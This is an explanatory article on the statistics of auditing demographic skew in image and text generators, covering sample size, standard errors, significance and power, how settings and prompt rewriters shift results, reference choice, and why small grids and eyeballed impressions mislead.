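# How many samples it takes to detect a demographic skew in a generative model

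## What random samples reveal about a generator

A demographic audit of a generative model measures how often the model's outputs show people of a given gender, race, skin tone or age. In response to a written prompt, an image model such as Stable Diffusion might produce a picture of a lawyer, and a text model might produce a short biography of one. The prompt usually leaves the lawyer's gender and ethnicity open, so each output determines them. Auditors compare the proportion of each group across many outputs with a reference distribution, such as equal numbers of men and women or the make-up of the real profession, and call a difference a skew.

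Most published audits cover image models, and many are small. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) covers 30 professions, with 50 images of each profession from each model. We can use statistics to work out whether 50 images are enough to support a claim about a model that could produce millions, and the same calculations apply to text. Below, "generator" means any model that returns a new random output each time someone asks. Gender and race mean what a viewer perceives in the output, since a generated person has no identity to report.

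### Why nobody can look up the share

Many image generators are diffusion models. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026) describes how these models start from pure random noise, which a neural network removes step by step until a picture remains. The prompt guides the removal, but the starting noise changes with each request because the software derives it from a new seed, the number that fixes the random choices behind one output. The same prompt can therefore produce a picture of a woman with one seed and a man with the next. Text generators instead draw each word or word fragment at random, using probabilities the model computes for every possible option.

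For a given generator, prompt and settings, the share of women, p, is the probability that the next output shows a woman. It has an exact value, but no file contains it. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, point out that a generator does not label its outputs, so somebody has to generate a sample, assign each output to a group and count.

If a text model settles the person's gender in a single word, an auditor with access to the model's internal probabilities can read p directly, without sampling. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends doing this in tests of language models whenever possible. The method does not work for pictures, or for a biography in which the gender emerges over several sentences.

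An audit based on random samples estimates a generator's skew, and a second audit of the same generator will usually give a slightly different estimate. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing language models, most of the evaluation literature has treated a score as a direct measurement and reported it without an error bar, even though the same model's score can vary between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models.

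### The binomial model and the standard error

Suppose an auditor requests n outputs, each with a fresh seed, and counts the women. If the outputs are independent and each has the same probability p of showing a woman, the count follows a binomial distribution, the one that also governs the number of heads in n tosses of a coin. The probability of exactly k women is

C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

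where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n outputs show women. Roos and colleagues use this model for their own image counts. It has a consequence that surprises people: a perfectly balanced generator returns exactly 50 women in 100 outputs only about 8% of the time.

How far off is the estimate likely to be? Score each output 1 if it shows a woman and 0 otherwise. The average score is p. A score of 1 lies 1 − p above that average and occurs with probability p; a score of 0 lies p below it and occurs with probability 1 − p. The average squared distance, or variance, of one score is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent scores add up, so the count has variance np(1 − p). The estimate is the count divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². That leaves p(1 − p)/n, and the square root brings it back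 to the scale of the share itself:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true share that comes from random sampling alone. Because n sits under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many outputs, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. For a share of 50%, in percentage points:

| Outputs (n) | Standard error | 95% margin (1.96 × standard error) |
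|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | ±31.0 |
| 100 | 5.0 | ±9.8 |
| 400 | 2.5 | ±4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | ±3.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | ±1.0 |

These are worst-case figures, because p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5. With a share of 90% and 100 outputs, the standard error is 3.0 points. In a real audit p is unknown, so the auditor uses the observed proportion instead.

### Intervals, tests and the two ways to be wrong

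If 62 of 100 outputs in an audit show women, the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100), or 4.9 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval from 52.5% to 71.5%. The table's last column is calculated the same way, and published audits use this method too. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), which counts men and women in pictures of occupations, gives a margin of about ±9.8 points for its groups of 100 images. For a side comparison with only 20 images per occupation, the margin is around ±20 points.

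The 95% describes how often the method works over repeated samples. If a thousand auditors each drew 100 outputs from this generator and computed a 95% interval, about 950 of the intervals would contain the true share. Any one interval either contains it or does not. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the long-run figure holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct. Even trained people misread these intervals. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how people read statistical results. In one, only about 2% of 562 Dutch students and researchers recognised that all six statements about an interval were false, including the statement that the true value has a 95% probability of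 lying in that particular interval.

A significance test assumes that the generator matches the reference distribution, here equal shares, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a count at least as far from 50 as 62 is. The binomial formula gives a probability of 2.1%, called the P value. Since this is below the customary cut-off of 5%, which the auditor should fix in advance, the auditor reports a skew. The same test works when the reference shares are unequal. *A Sample/Population Size Activity* (Smith, 2004) works through a sample of 1,000 with 35% successes where 40% was expected. The P value there is 0.13%, so a gap of 5 points in 1,000 draws is stronger evidence than a gap of 12 points in 100.

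A test can go wrong in two ways. With 100 outputs and a 5% cut-off, the auditor reports a skew whenever the number of women is 39 or fewer, or 61 or more. A perfectly balanced generator lands in that zone 3.5% of the time, and each such case is a false alarm. (Counts are whole numbers, so the rate cannot come out at exactly 5%.)

The opposite mistake is to miss a real skew. Suppose a generator's true share of women is 60%, but an audit of 100 outputs happens to contain 57 women. The test does not detect the skew. The auditor would be wrong to conclude that the generator is balanced, because the confidence interval of 47% to 67% includes both 50% and 60%.

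Power is the probability that the test detects a skew of a given size. For this generator, which has a ten-point skew, it is the chance of getting 61 or more women in 100 outputs, which is 46%. With 400 outputs, the power rises to about 98%.

### The number of possible outputs does not matter

The standard error doesn't depend on how many pictures the generator could produce, though many people expect it to. Before a class exercise on the subject, 53% of Smith's 30 statistics students thought it seemed right that a reliable sample must contain at least 10% of the population.

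One exercise used samples from populations of 400, 1,000 and 10,000 people, each 40% female. Sampling n people without replacement from a population of N multiplies the standard error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), which is close to 1 unless the sample is a large part of the population. The standard error is 7.4 percentage points for 40 people out of 400 and 7.7 for 40 out of 10,000. Two samples that each cover 10% of their population can have very different standard errors, such as 7.4 points for 40 out of 400 and 1.5 for 1,000 out of 10,000. According to Macmillan's *Sampling from large populations*, a page from a statistics textbook, population size makes essentially no difference once the population is more than 20 times the size of the sample. It compares sampling to tasting soup, where one spoonful from a well-stirred pot works equally well whether the pot is small or large.

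The number of outputs a generator can produce is far beyond that limit, and Teo and colleagues treat it as infinite. Even if a generator accepted only 32-bit seeds, about 4.3 billion of them, the finite population correction for a sample of 1,000 outputs would differ from 1 by less than one part in a million. Fresh random seeds also make the sample random, which is hard for pollsters to achieve because people can decline to answer a survey.

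### Errors that more outputs leave in place

Survey researchers distinguish random error from systematic error. Bit by Bit's *The total survey error framework*, a section of a book on social research, illustrates the difference with 1,000 imagined repetitions of one survey. The scatter among the results is the random error, or variance, and the distance between their average and the truth is the systematic error, or bias. A demographic audit has three sources of error. Chance determines which outputs the auditor gets, the person or program that assigns each output to a group makes mistakes, and the prompts or settings may not represent how people use the generator. Adding outputs reliably reduces only the error from chance.

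A large unrepresentative sample can be less accurate than a small random one. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccinations. One recruited about 250,000 Facebook users a week. The formula for simple random samples gives a standard error of roughly 0.1 percentage points at that size, but by May 2021 the survey's estimate was 17 points too high. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points at that time, and its intervals had contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April, the Facebook survey was about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. Scientific American's *The Secret Sauce in Opinion Polling* gives a similar comparison for the 2016 US election, in which 2.3 million slightly unrepresentative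 responses would have had the same expected error as 400 random ones.

A biased labeller can also make an audit find a skew that the generator doesn't have. Suppose the generator is balanced but the labeller mistakes 4% of the women for men and never errs the other way, so that the measured share of women centres on 48%. The test falsely reports a skew about 5% of the time with 100 outputs and about 98% of the time with 10,000. Greenland and colleagues explain that a small P value indicates that the data fit the full set of assumptions poorly, but doesn't identify which assumption is at fault.

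The relative importance of labelling and prompt wording can vary greatly between tasks. In a test on 141 safety questions, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes 43.8% of the variance to differences among three judges and under 0.5% to the wording of the prompt. That ranking can't be assumed to hold for pictures of people. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that one image generator returned over 90% men for "a human being" and 72.5% women for "someone". Across both generators in that audit and all four prompts, 61.5% of 3,200 images showed women. The simple formula gives that figure a margin of only ±1.7 points, but the figure describes neither generator because the two leaned in opposite directions.

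An auditor who wants to draw conclusions about prompts beyond those on the list therefore needs to calculate uncertainty differently. *New Report* (2026), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes, for AI tests in general, between performance on a fixed set of questions and performance on the wider population of questions that the set represents.

A generator's settings can change the skew even when the prompt stays the same. Roos and colleagues asked one version of Stable Diffusion for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of noise-removal steps. The share of images with the stereotypical gender ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%. They counted at least 673 images at every setting, which keeps the standard error of each share below 0.9 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

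For text models the equivalent setting is the temperature, which controls how strongly the random draw favours the most probable words. Lowering it makes repeated answers agree more often, which an auditor might mistake for greater precision. Miller advises against lowering it unless the lower temperature is what is being studied. At temperature zero the model always gives its most probable answer, so a generator that answers "woman" 60% of the time at the ordinary setting would answer "woman" every time.

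## Defining what is measured: system, settings, groups and reference

The probability p that a generator's output shows a woman has a definite value only after an auditor fixes the model version, the route by which requests reach the model, the prompt, the sampling settings and the rule for sorting outputs into groups. If any of these changes, p may change too, and a larger sample only estimates the wrong p more precisely. The auditor should write down these choices and the reference distribution before generating any outputs, because someone who picks the categories or the reference after seeing the counts can often find a combination that gives the preferred answer.

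A complete definition might be "the probability that an image with exactly one visible face shows a woman, when Stable Diffusion 2.1 receives the prompt 'A portrait photo of a lawyer' with 50 noise-removal steps and a guidance scale of 7.5". The definition needs this much detail because each part can change the result.

### The model and the software around it

In a hosted product, other software may change the prompt before the image model receives it. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Image generation*, a chat model that calls the image tool automatically revises the user's prompt. The response includes the revised text, so an auditor can save it with each image. OpenAI also lets developers call an image model directly. Google's Imagen 3 and 4 have a similar rewriter, which is on by default according to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* but can be switched off in the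 request.

Some of these changes target demographics. In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a system-level technique for prompts that describe a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". The company reported that users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it. An audit from June 2022 and one from August therefore measured different systems under the same name. For the later DALL·E 3, Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* describes a prompt-rewriting step aimed at "more diverse and higher-quality images". Microsoft's customers couldn't turn it off, and the rewritten text could differ from one request to the next. Microsoft retired the model in March 2026, so nobody can repeat an old audit on its service.

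A prompt rewriter can greatly change the measured skew. Suppose an image model draws women for 10% of requests for "a doctor", and a rewriter inserts the word "female" into 40% of those requests. If the model always draws a woman when the word is inserted, the product's share of women is 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 10%, or 46%. An auditor who reaches the image model directly would correctly report 10%, but users of the product would see 46%.

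Downloading an open model doesn't remove the problem entirely. Several recent image models contain a language model that interprets the prompt according to a standing instruction, called a system prompt, which users normally don't see. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, measured skew in two such models with and without the system prompt, on a scale from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (the largest possible skew). Removing it lowered the average score of Qwen-Image from 0.902 to 0.890 and that of SANA1.5 from 0.876 to 0.867, although SANA1.5's gender score rose slightly. On plain occupation prompts, replacing the default with a fixed fairness instruction raised both models' scores, while replacing it with instructions written for each prompt lowered them. Because the direction of the effect is hard to guess, auditors should record the exact text of the system prompt.

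Version names can also be misleading. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* describes a text model name whose underlying version the company regularly updates, and its *chatgpt-image-latest* describes an image model name that points to a version previously used in ChatGPT. An update during an audit would mix two generators in one estimate. The auditor should use a fixed version where the provider offers one, and record the date of every request either way.

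### Truncation

Before diffusion models took over, the leading image generators were generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN turns a list of random numbers into a picture in one pass, without gradual noise removal. In the StyleGAN family, the network first converts the random numbers into an intermediate list, w, which controls the features of the face. Truncation moves w towards its average, w̄, before the network draws the picture:

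w′ = w̄ + γ(w − w̄)

With γ = 1 nothing changes. With γ = 0.5 every w moves halfway to the average, and with γ = 0 every request returns the same average face. Developers accept the loss of variety because faces close to the average tend to look better. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022), annotators who were shown pairs of images preferred the version with γ = 0.5 to the untruncated one 58.7% of the time.

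The same paper measured how truncation changes the share of each perceived race. The generator, StyleGAN2-ADA, was trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 face photographs from Flickr. Annotators labelled 1,000 randomly chosen photographs and 1,000 images generated under each condition. They perceived 69% of the people in the photographs as white, 4% as Black and 27% as neither. Without truncation, the generator roughly reproduced these shares. At γ = 0.5, the share of Black faces fell from 4% to 0%.

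Chance can't explain the fall. A generator with a true share of 4% would produce about 40 Black faces in 1,000 images. Even if the reported 0% is a rounded figure and stands for as many as four faces, so low a count would occur less than once in a trillion such samples. (A count of zero would still not prove that the generator never draws a Black face.)

Maluleke and colleagues also trained generators on mixtures with 20%, 50% and 80% Black faces, the rest being white. Each training share fell within the 95% interval around the generated share. At a share of 20%, 1,000 images give a margin of about ±2.5 points, so the result rules out large shifts but not small ones. They then used a classifier to label 10,000 images at each of 11 truncation levels. Truncation increased the share of whichever group, Black or white, was the majority in training. Two auditors who test the same trained network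 at different values of γ can therefore correctly report different degrees of skew.

### Guidance and step count in diffusion models

Maluleke and colleagues suggested checking whether guidance, a common setting in diffusion models, has a similar effect. At each noise-removal step, a model with guidance makes one prediction that takes the prompt into account and one that ignores it. The software then exaggerates the difference:

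guided prediction = prediction with prompt + g × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

A larger guidance scale g makes images follow the prompt more closely but reduces their variety. Roos and colleagues tested its effect on small diffusion models trained on deliberately biased data, including coloured digits and a set of faces in which most young people were women and most old people were men. They counted how often the generated images followed the association in the training data. The association was weaker than in the training data with low guidance and few steps, and stronger with high guidance, so the same trained model can appear to reduce or amplify bias depending on these settings.

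The number of steps had its own effect on the skew. In one experiment with coloured digits, changing only the step count raised the proportion of images that followed the association from 46% to 74%, with little visible change in quality. In the Stable Diffusion 2.1 images of lawyers, the stereotypical gender's share rose only from 94.9% to 98.7%, but the other group's share fell by about three-quarters, from 5.1% to 1.3%. As the number of steps grew, a score for image quality levelled off early, while the skew kept growing.

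Sample sizes vary a lot between settings because each additional step takes computing time. Roos and colleagues had 5,990 usable images at 6 steps and 673 at 250. If the lowest and highest proportions belong to these two settings, their standard errors are 0.28 and 0.44 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is √(0.28² + 0.44²), or about 0.52 points, and the observed difference of 3.8 points is about seven times as large. With only 100 images per setting, an auditor would expect about five women in one setting and one in the other, and chance could easily produce or hide such a gap.

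Roos and colleagues argue that a very large number of steps best shows what the model learned, because the software then follows the model's equations most exactly. That is sensible for a claim about training, but an auditor making a claim about what people see should use the settings that people use, which are usually the defaults.

### Sorting outputs into groups

Some outputs show no face or several faces, and how an auditor handles them becomes part of the definition of p. Roos and colleagues kept a lawyer image only if their software found a single face, clear of the edges. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, also required a single face and dropped every image for which their classifier predicted gender with a probability below 0.9.

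Such filters leave the measured shares unchanged only if they remove all groups at the same rate. Suppose a filter rejects 10% of the men and 30% of the women in a set of 1,000 images showing 600 men and 400 women. That leaves 540 men and 280 women, so the share of women drops from 40% to 34%. Readers can judge this risk if a study reports how many images were rejected and labels a few of them by hand.

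Most audits use two genders. Roos and colleagues and Seshadri and colleagues both do so, while acknowledging that gender is not binary. This means the audit cannot identify non-binary people, but Seshadri and colleagues point out that guessing a non-binary identity from someone's appearance would risk misrepresenting a marginalised group. Park and colleagues use three gender categories and still list fixed categories as a limitation. Generated people pose a further difficulty because, as Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues observe in *Stable Bias*, common definitions of diversity rely on the social categories of real people.

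Race raises the same problem, with more room for disagreement. Maluleke and colleagues started with FairFace, a photograph collection that uses seven racial groups. These groups came from the US census categories, with Native Americans and Pacific Islanders dropped for lack of images and Asians split into four groups. Maluleke and colleagues reduced the seven groups to Black, white and neither, because annotators disagreed less about these. An audit with these three categories can't detect a generator that replaces every Indian face with an East Asian one.

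Measuring skin tone avoids guessing anyone's ancestry, but lighting and drawing style affect the result. Maluleke and colleagues rejected skin tone partly because skin colour alone doesn't separate the race categories in FairFace. There are also several scales. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* reports three: the ten-tone Monk scale, the eleven-tone PERLA scale and the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. The paper gives averages for Monk and PERLA, but an average can hide how the tones are distributed. A mean of 5 on the Monk scale could come from a generator that draws only medium skin or from one that draws half its people at 2 and half at 8.

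Measuring each attribute separately also hides skews in combinations of attributes. If all the women in a sample have light skin and all the men have dark skin, in equal numbers, the audit finds perfect balance in gender and in skin tone even though no dark-skinned women appear. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) criticizes most demographic fairness evaluations for this. An auditor who cares about combinations has to define them as groups from the start.

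### Choosing the reference

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, finds that some studies compare generators' output with equal shares for each group and others with real-world figures such as workforce statistics. A third option is to compare it with the training data. Equal shares test whether the generator favours a group at all, workforce statistics test whether it matches a profession as it currently is, and training data test whether the model changed the proportions it learned from.

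The equal share for each group depends on how many categories are used. With FairFace's seven groups, the equal share for Black people is 14%. With the three groups of Maluleke and colleagues, it is 33%. A generator that draws 14% Black faces is therefore balanced by the first standard and heavily skewed by the second. Park and colleagues use equal shares throughout, but call the appropriate distribution an open question that depends on context.

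Comparing a model's outputs with a population requires choosing which population to use. Most of the models in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* over-represent white faces, but Hunyuan, from the Chinese company Tencent, produced about 90% Asian faces for neutral prompts. That is far above Asia's roughly 60% share of the world population, but close to what one would expect for users in China. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes an image system that lets the user choose the reference, which can be equal shares, regional or global statistics, or a custom target.

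Whether a model is judged skewed can depend heavily on the reference, as the example of engineers shows. Seshadri and colleagues generated 500 Stable Diffusion images for each occupation and prompt, and found about 10% women among the engineers. A count of 50 women in 500 images gives a 95% interval from 7.4% to 12.6%. The training figures come from the paper, but the workforce figure in the table is invented for illustration.

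| Reference | Women in the reference | Gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | −40 points | Skewed |
| All training images with "engineer" in the caption | 25% | −15 points | Skewed |
| A country where 15% of engineers are women | 15% | −5 points | Skewed |
| Training images whose captions don't mention gender | 10% | 0 points | No skew detected |

The main argument of the paper by Seshadri and colleagues concerns the difference between the second and last rows, which both describe the training data. People who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, captions stated the gender for 68% of the images of female mechanics and 30% of the images of male mechanics. An audit prompt such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" doesn't mention gender, so it resembles only the captions without gender words, and women are rarer in the images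 with those captions. Comparing the generated images with all the training images therefore exaggerates how much the model reduces the share of women, because part of the gap comes from comparing different kinds of text.

They measured this effect across 62 occupations by comparing training and generated images. Their measure of amplification is the generated share's distance from 50% minus the training share's distance from 50%. For engineers, it is 40 − 25 = 15 points with all captions and 40 − 40 = 0 with the gender-free ones. Averaged over occupations and four prompts, amplification was 12.57 points with all captions, 8.66 without captions that mention gender, and 4.35 when the researchers also selected the captions most similar to the prompts. When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, it was 0.68 points.

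That last figure somewhat understates the model's amplification, because captions such as "female mechanic" specify the gender. For captions without gender words, the remaining amplification was 2.05 points. The mismatch between texts therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the apparent amplification in this model. The argument also concerns only where the skew arose, and someone who asks for an engineer still gets a woman one time in ten. The survey by Smith and colleagues cites the engineer figures of 10% and 25% as an example of amplification, but omits the correction that the paper was written to make.

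Training data are an awkward reference for two more reasons. First, developers often filter the data before training, so the auditor has to say which version is the reference. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that models trained on filtered data sometimes generated more men than models trained on the original set. Second, the training shares in the engineer example are estimates from at most 500 images, so they have their own standard error. About half of the captions mention gender, since 25% lies midway between the 10% for captions without gender words and the 40% for captions with them. That leaves roughly 250 images in the last row of the table, and the gap of zero has a margin of about ±4.6 points.

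Finally, the auditor needs to decide how large a gap matters. Smith and colleagues find that most studies name an ideal but no tolerance around it, so nobody can say whether a generator passes. One exception in their survey, a 2023 study by Naik and Nushi, set a tolerance of 5 percentage points around US workforce figures and found only 8 of 43 occupations within it. Without a tolerance, the result depends on how many images the auditor uses. If a generator's true share of women is 51%, it will almost always fail a test against equal shares at the 5% significance level with 100,000 images, and almost always pass with 100.

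## Why looking at a handful of outputs misleads

Many opinions about a generator's skew rest on far fewer than 100 outputs. Someone types "a doctor", sees four pictures and decides that the model is fair or sexist. Those four pictures may be unrepresentative by chance, even if the viewer counts them correctly. People also tend to misjudge proportions by eye, and can do so even with thousands of faces in front of them. A larger sample reduces the error from chance, but it doesn't remove the need to count.

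### What chance does to a small grid

A balanced generator returns four people of the same gender in 12.5% of four-image grids, since four women and four men each have a probability of 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Two men and two women appear in 37.5% of grids, and a 3–1 split in 50%, so most grids from a balanced generator look unbalanced. With nine images, a 7–2 split or a more uneven one occurs 18% of the time.

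Small grids can also hide a real skew. If a generator draws 70% men, a four-image grid will show two men and two women with probability 6 × 0.7² × 0.3², or 26%, and more women than men another 8% of the time. About one grid in three therefore shows no male majority. Rare groups are even easier to miss. If a group has a 10% share, ten images will include nobody from it 35% of the time.

| Images viewed | Balanced generator: at least three-quarters are one gender | Generator with 70% men: no male majority | Group with a 10% share: absent |
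|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62.5% | 35% | 66% |
| 9 | 18% | 10% | 39% |
| 10 | 11% | 15% | 35% |
| 20 | 4% | 5% | 12% |

(The third column rises between nine and ten images because ten can split evenly and nine can't.)

Four images are too few to show a statistically significant gender skew at the 5% level, because even four people of the same gender give a P value of 12.5%. The smallest sample that can show one is six images, which give a P value of 3.1% if all six people have the same gender. The generator with 70% men produces such a set only 12% of the time, so a test on six images would miss its skew 88% of the time.

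A grid of four men is still some evidence of a skew. The generator with 70% men produces one 24% of the time, about four times as often as a balanced generator, which does so 6.25% of the time. But the next grid may well look different. If two people each request one grid from the skewed generator, both see a male majority only 42% of the time. Otherwise, at least one of them gets a grid that seems to contradict the claim of bias, so they could disagree even if both counted correctly.

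Comparing two generators from a handful of outputs is no more reliable than judging one. Suppose 70% of one generator's images show men, 50% of the other's do, and a reviewer looks at four images from each. The balanced generator's set contains more men 17% of the time, and the two sets tie 24% of the time, so the reviewer ranks the generators correctly in only about 60% of comparisons.

### Which grids people get to see

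These calculations assume that the viewer sees a random grid, and grids on social media are rarely random. Suppose 1,000 people each request four images from a balanced generator. On average, 62 or 63 of them get four men. If only those people post their grids because the others find theirs uninteresting, a reader sees dozens of genuine all-male grids from a generator with no skew. The reader can't estimate the generator's share of men from these posts without knowing how many grids went unposted.

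Regenerating images can have the opposite effect, making a generator look less skewed than it is. Suppose someone uses the generator that produces 70% men and, whenever a grid shows only men, discards it and asks again. Women make up 30% of the generator's output but an average of 39% of the images in the grids this person saves.

Selection can happen even within a single grid, because a viewer who hasn't decided what to look for may notice gender, skin tone, age, glasses or clothing. If five such features were independent and each divided people evenly into two types, 49% of grids would have at least one feature that was the same in all four images and so looked like a pattern.

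### The law of small numbers

People trained in statistics make this mistake too. In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, first published in 1971, Tversky and Kahneman (1982) asked people at meetings of the Mathematical Psychology Group and the American Psychological Association to imagine a researcher who had tested 20 subjects and found a significant effect, 2.23 standard errors from zero. The researcher would then test ten more subjects and analyse them separately. Respondents estimated how likely the new group was to also give a significant result on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the expected direction.

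The median answer was 85%, but the correct figure is a little under half. Halving the number of subjects makes the standard error √2 times as large. Even if the effect is real and exactly as large as the first study found, the new result would therefore lie on average only 2.23/√2, or 1.58, standard errors from zero. That is below the one-tailed cut-off of 1.64, so the new result would miss significance slightly more often than not.

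The law of large numbers is the theorem that the average of a random sample approaches the true average as the sample grows. Tversky and Kahneman gave the name "law of small numbers" to the mistaken belief that a small sample resembles its source as closely as a large one does. Someone who holds this belief takes a four-image grid split 2–2 between two groups as confirmation that a generator is balanced and a 4–0 split as proof that it isn't, and expects a second grid to repeat the first.

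Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, found the same tendency in experiments that gave participants an incentive to answer accurately. Participants overestimated how likely short sequences of coin flips were to be balanced between heads and tails. They also underestimated how likely large samples are to come out close to half heads. In 1,000 flips, the proportion of heads falls between 45% and 55% about 99.9% of the time.

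Gender counts from a balanced generator follow the same formula as coin flips, so the finding probably carries over to audits. If so, people will tend to trust a grid of four images too much and a count of 1,000 too little. Someone who sees a 2–2 grid may then dismiss a careful audit that found 60% men, although the grid is almost no evidence against it.

### Judging a proportion by eye

Scrolling through hundreds of outputs removes most of the chance error only if the viewer can accurately estimate proportions by eye. Psychologists have tested this ability with grids of real faces. In *Minority salience and the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*, Kardosh, Sklar and colleagues (2022) report 12 experiments with 942 participants in the United States and Israel. In one design, participants saw 20 grids, each with 100 photographs of Black and white people, for two seconds per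 grid, then estimated the overall percentage of each group.

Scientific American's *People Think Minority Groups Are Bigger Than They Really Are* reports that 82.6% of participants across all the experiments overestimated the share of minority faces in the grids they saw. When 25% of the faces were Black, white participants estimated 43.2% on average and Black participants 43.4%. When 45% were Black, the average estimates were 58.9% and 56.2%, so both groups took a minority for a majority. In a separate experiment with 5% Black faces, the average estimate was 14.8%. Participants who gave an estimate after every grid, and so had little to remember, also overestimated.

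Participants' average impression was 18 percentage points too high, which is a large error by the standards of sampling. Twenty grids contain 2,000 face images, and when the share is 25%, a count of 2,000 random images has a standard error of about 1 point. A count of six random images has a standard error of about 18 points, so a participant who counted six randomly chosen faces would have done about as well as the typical participant who looked at all 2,000.

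Kardosh and colleagues call the error an "illusion of diversity" and attribute it to salience. People pay more attention to whatever is unusual and later remember it more easily, so members of a small group make a bigger impression than their number warrants. The illusion could affect opinions about generators, because someone who thinks a group is well represented has less reason to object. In the experiment with 5% Black faces, participants rated their support for doing more to increase diversity at a college programme on a scale from 0 to 100. Their support averaged 71.1 after they had seen the faces and 74.5 after a video that stated the 5% figure. The difference is small, and the percentage may not fully explain it, because the faces and the video also differed in other ways.

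### The dispute over the cause

Other psychologists accept that people overestimate small groups but disagree about why. In *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals*, Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022) consider the general effect well established, since it also occurs with a few blue marbles among many red ones. They dispute Kardosh and colleagues' claim that knowing who is a minority in society adds to the effect. Kardosh and colleagues based this claim on an experiment in which white participants overestimated a 25% minority more when it was Black than when it was white.

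However, the photographs had a white background, so darker faces may have been easier to see. Gayet and colleagues repeated the experiment with 199 participants, using both a white and a black background, and found that the pattern depended on the background. When they replaced the faces with light and dark grey discs in a test with another 195 participants, the background had the same effect. Because grey discs have no social meaning, the difference between Black and white faces doesn't need a social explanation.

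*Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) places the error at a later stage, when people turn an impression into a number. People who are unsure of a proportion tend to shift their estimate towards what they would expect of groups in general, so they overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones. This adjustment explained much of the systematic error in 100,170 estimates of demographic group sizes from 22 countries, far better than theories about attitudes to particular groups did. Guay and colleagues found the same errors when people estimated how many Americans own a washing machine or have a valid passport.

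Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, reply that this can't account for the grids with 45% Black faces. An adjusted answer lies between what a person saw and what they expected. To turn 45% into 59%, participants would have to expect at least 59%, which makes little sense for a minority. Kardosh and Sklar also cite the larger overestimates for Black than for white faces, which recurred in a preregistered replication.

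The argument about the 45% grids is the stronger of the two, because Gayet and colleagues have already offered a visual explanation for the difference between Black and white faces. But that explanation might also apply to the 45% grids: if dark faces stood out against a white background, that alone could have pushed the estimates above half. Kardosh and Sklar accept that salience and numerical adjustment probably both contribute. *AI assists adversarial collaboration* (June 2026) described a joint study in which an AI tool helped two opposing camps in the minority salience debate formalize their claims. Their confidence in the key hypotheses converged after they saw the results.

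Whatever the cause, people who judge quickly tend to overestimate a small group's share. Counting avoids this error under every explanation, so an auditor doesn't need to know which one is right. If background colour also affects the estimates, that is another reason to count, since generated portraits vary in background and lighting.

None of these experiments tested people auditing a generator. The participants saw photographs of real people for two seconds at a time, whereas someone checking an image model can look for as long as they like and can count four pictures without error. The findings are more relevant to someone who scrolls through several hundred outputs and reports an impression, though the size of the error could still be quite different. The grid experiments also varied only the proportions of Black and white faces, so applying the results to gender or age is an extrapolation.

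### One face in place of many

Another way to summarise many outputs is to blend them into a single portrait. *GLEaN* (Ding, Bent and Wendell, 2026) introduced a method of doing this for people without statistical training. The researchers gave Stable Diffusion XL, an open image model, 40 short prompts such as "a doctor" and "a felon", and generated a large batch of images for each. Software discarded images with no detectable face or with the head turned or tilted too far. It then rotated, scaled and shifted the rest so that the eyes were in the same place in every image. Each pixel in the portrait takes the median colour values of that pixel across the aligned images.

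A gender classifier labelled only six of the 40 portraits as women. Five of the six were among the 26 portraits of occupations, including the nurse and the receptionist. The portraits for criminal and marginalised identities had darker skin on average than those for white-collar jobs.

Ding and colleagues then tested the portraits on 291 people, recruited to match the US population in gender, age, race and political affiliation. Some saw the portraits and the others saw a table with three variables. Both groups recognised the gender and skin-tone biases and came away with less trust in AI outputs. The portrait group spent an average of 56 seconds on the material, and the table group spent 83. The groups didn't differ significantly on any of eight questions about comprehension, concern and intended behaviour. Three ratings of how well the format communicated slightly favoured the table, but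 not significantly.

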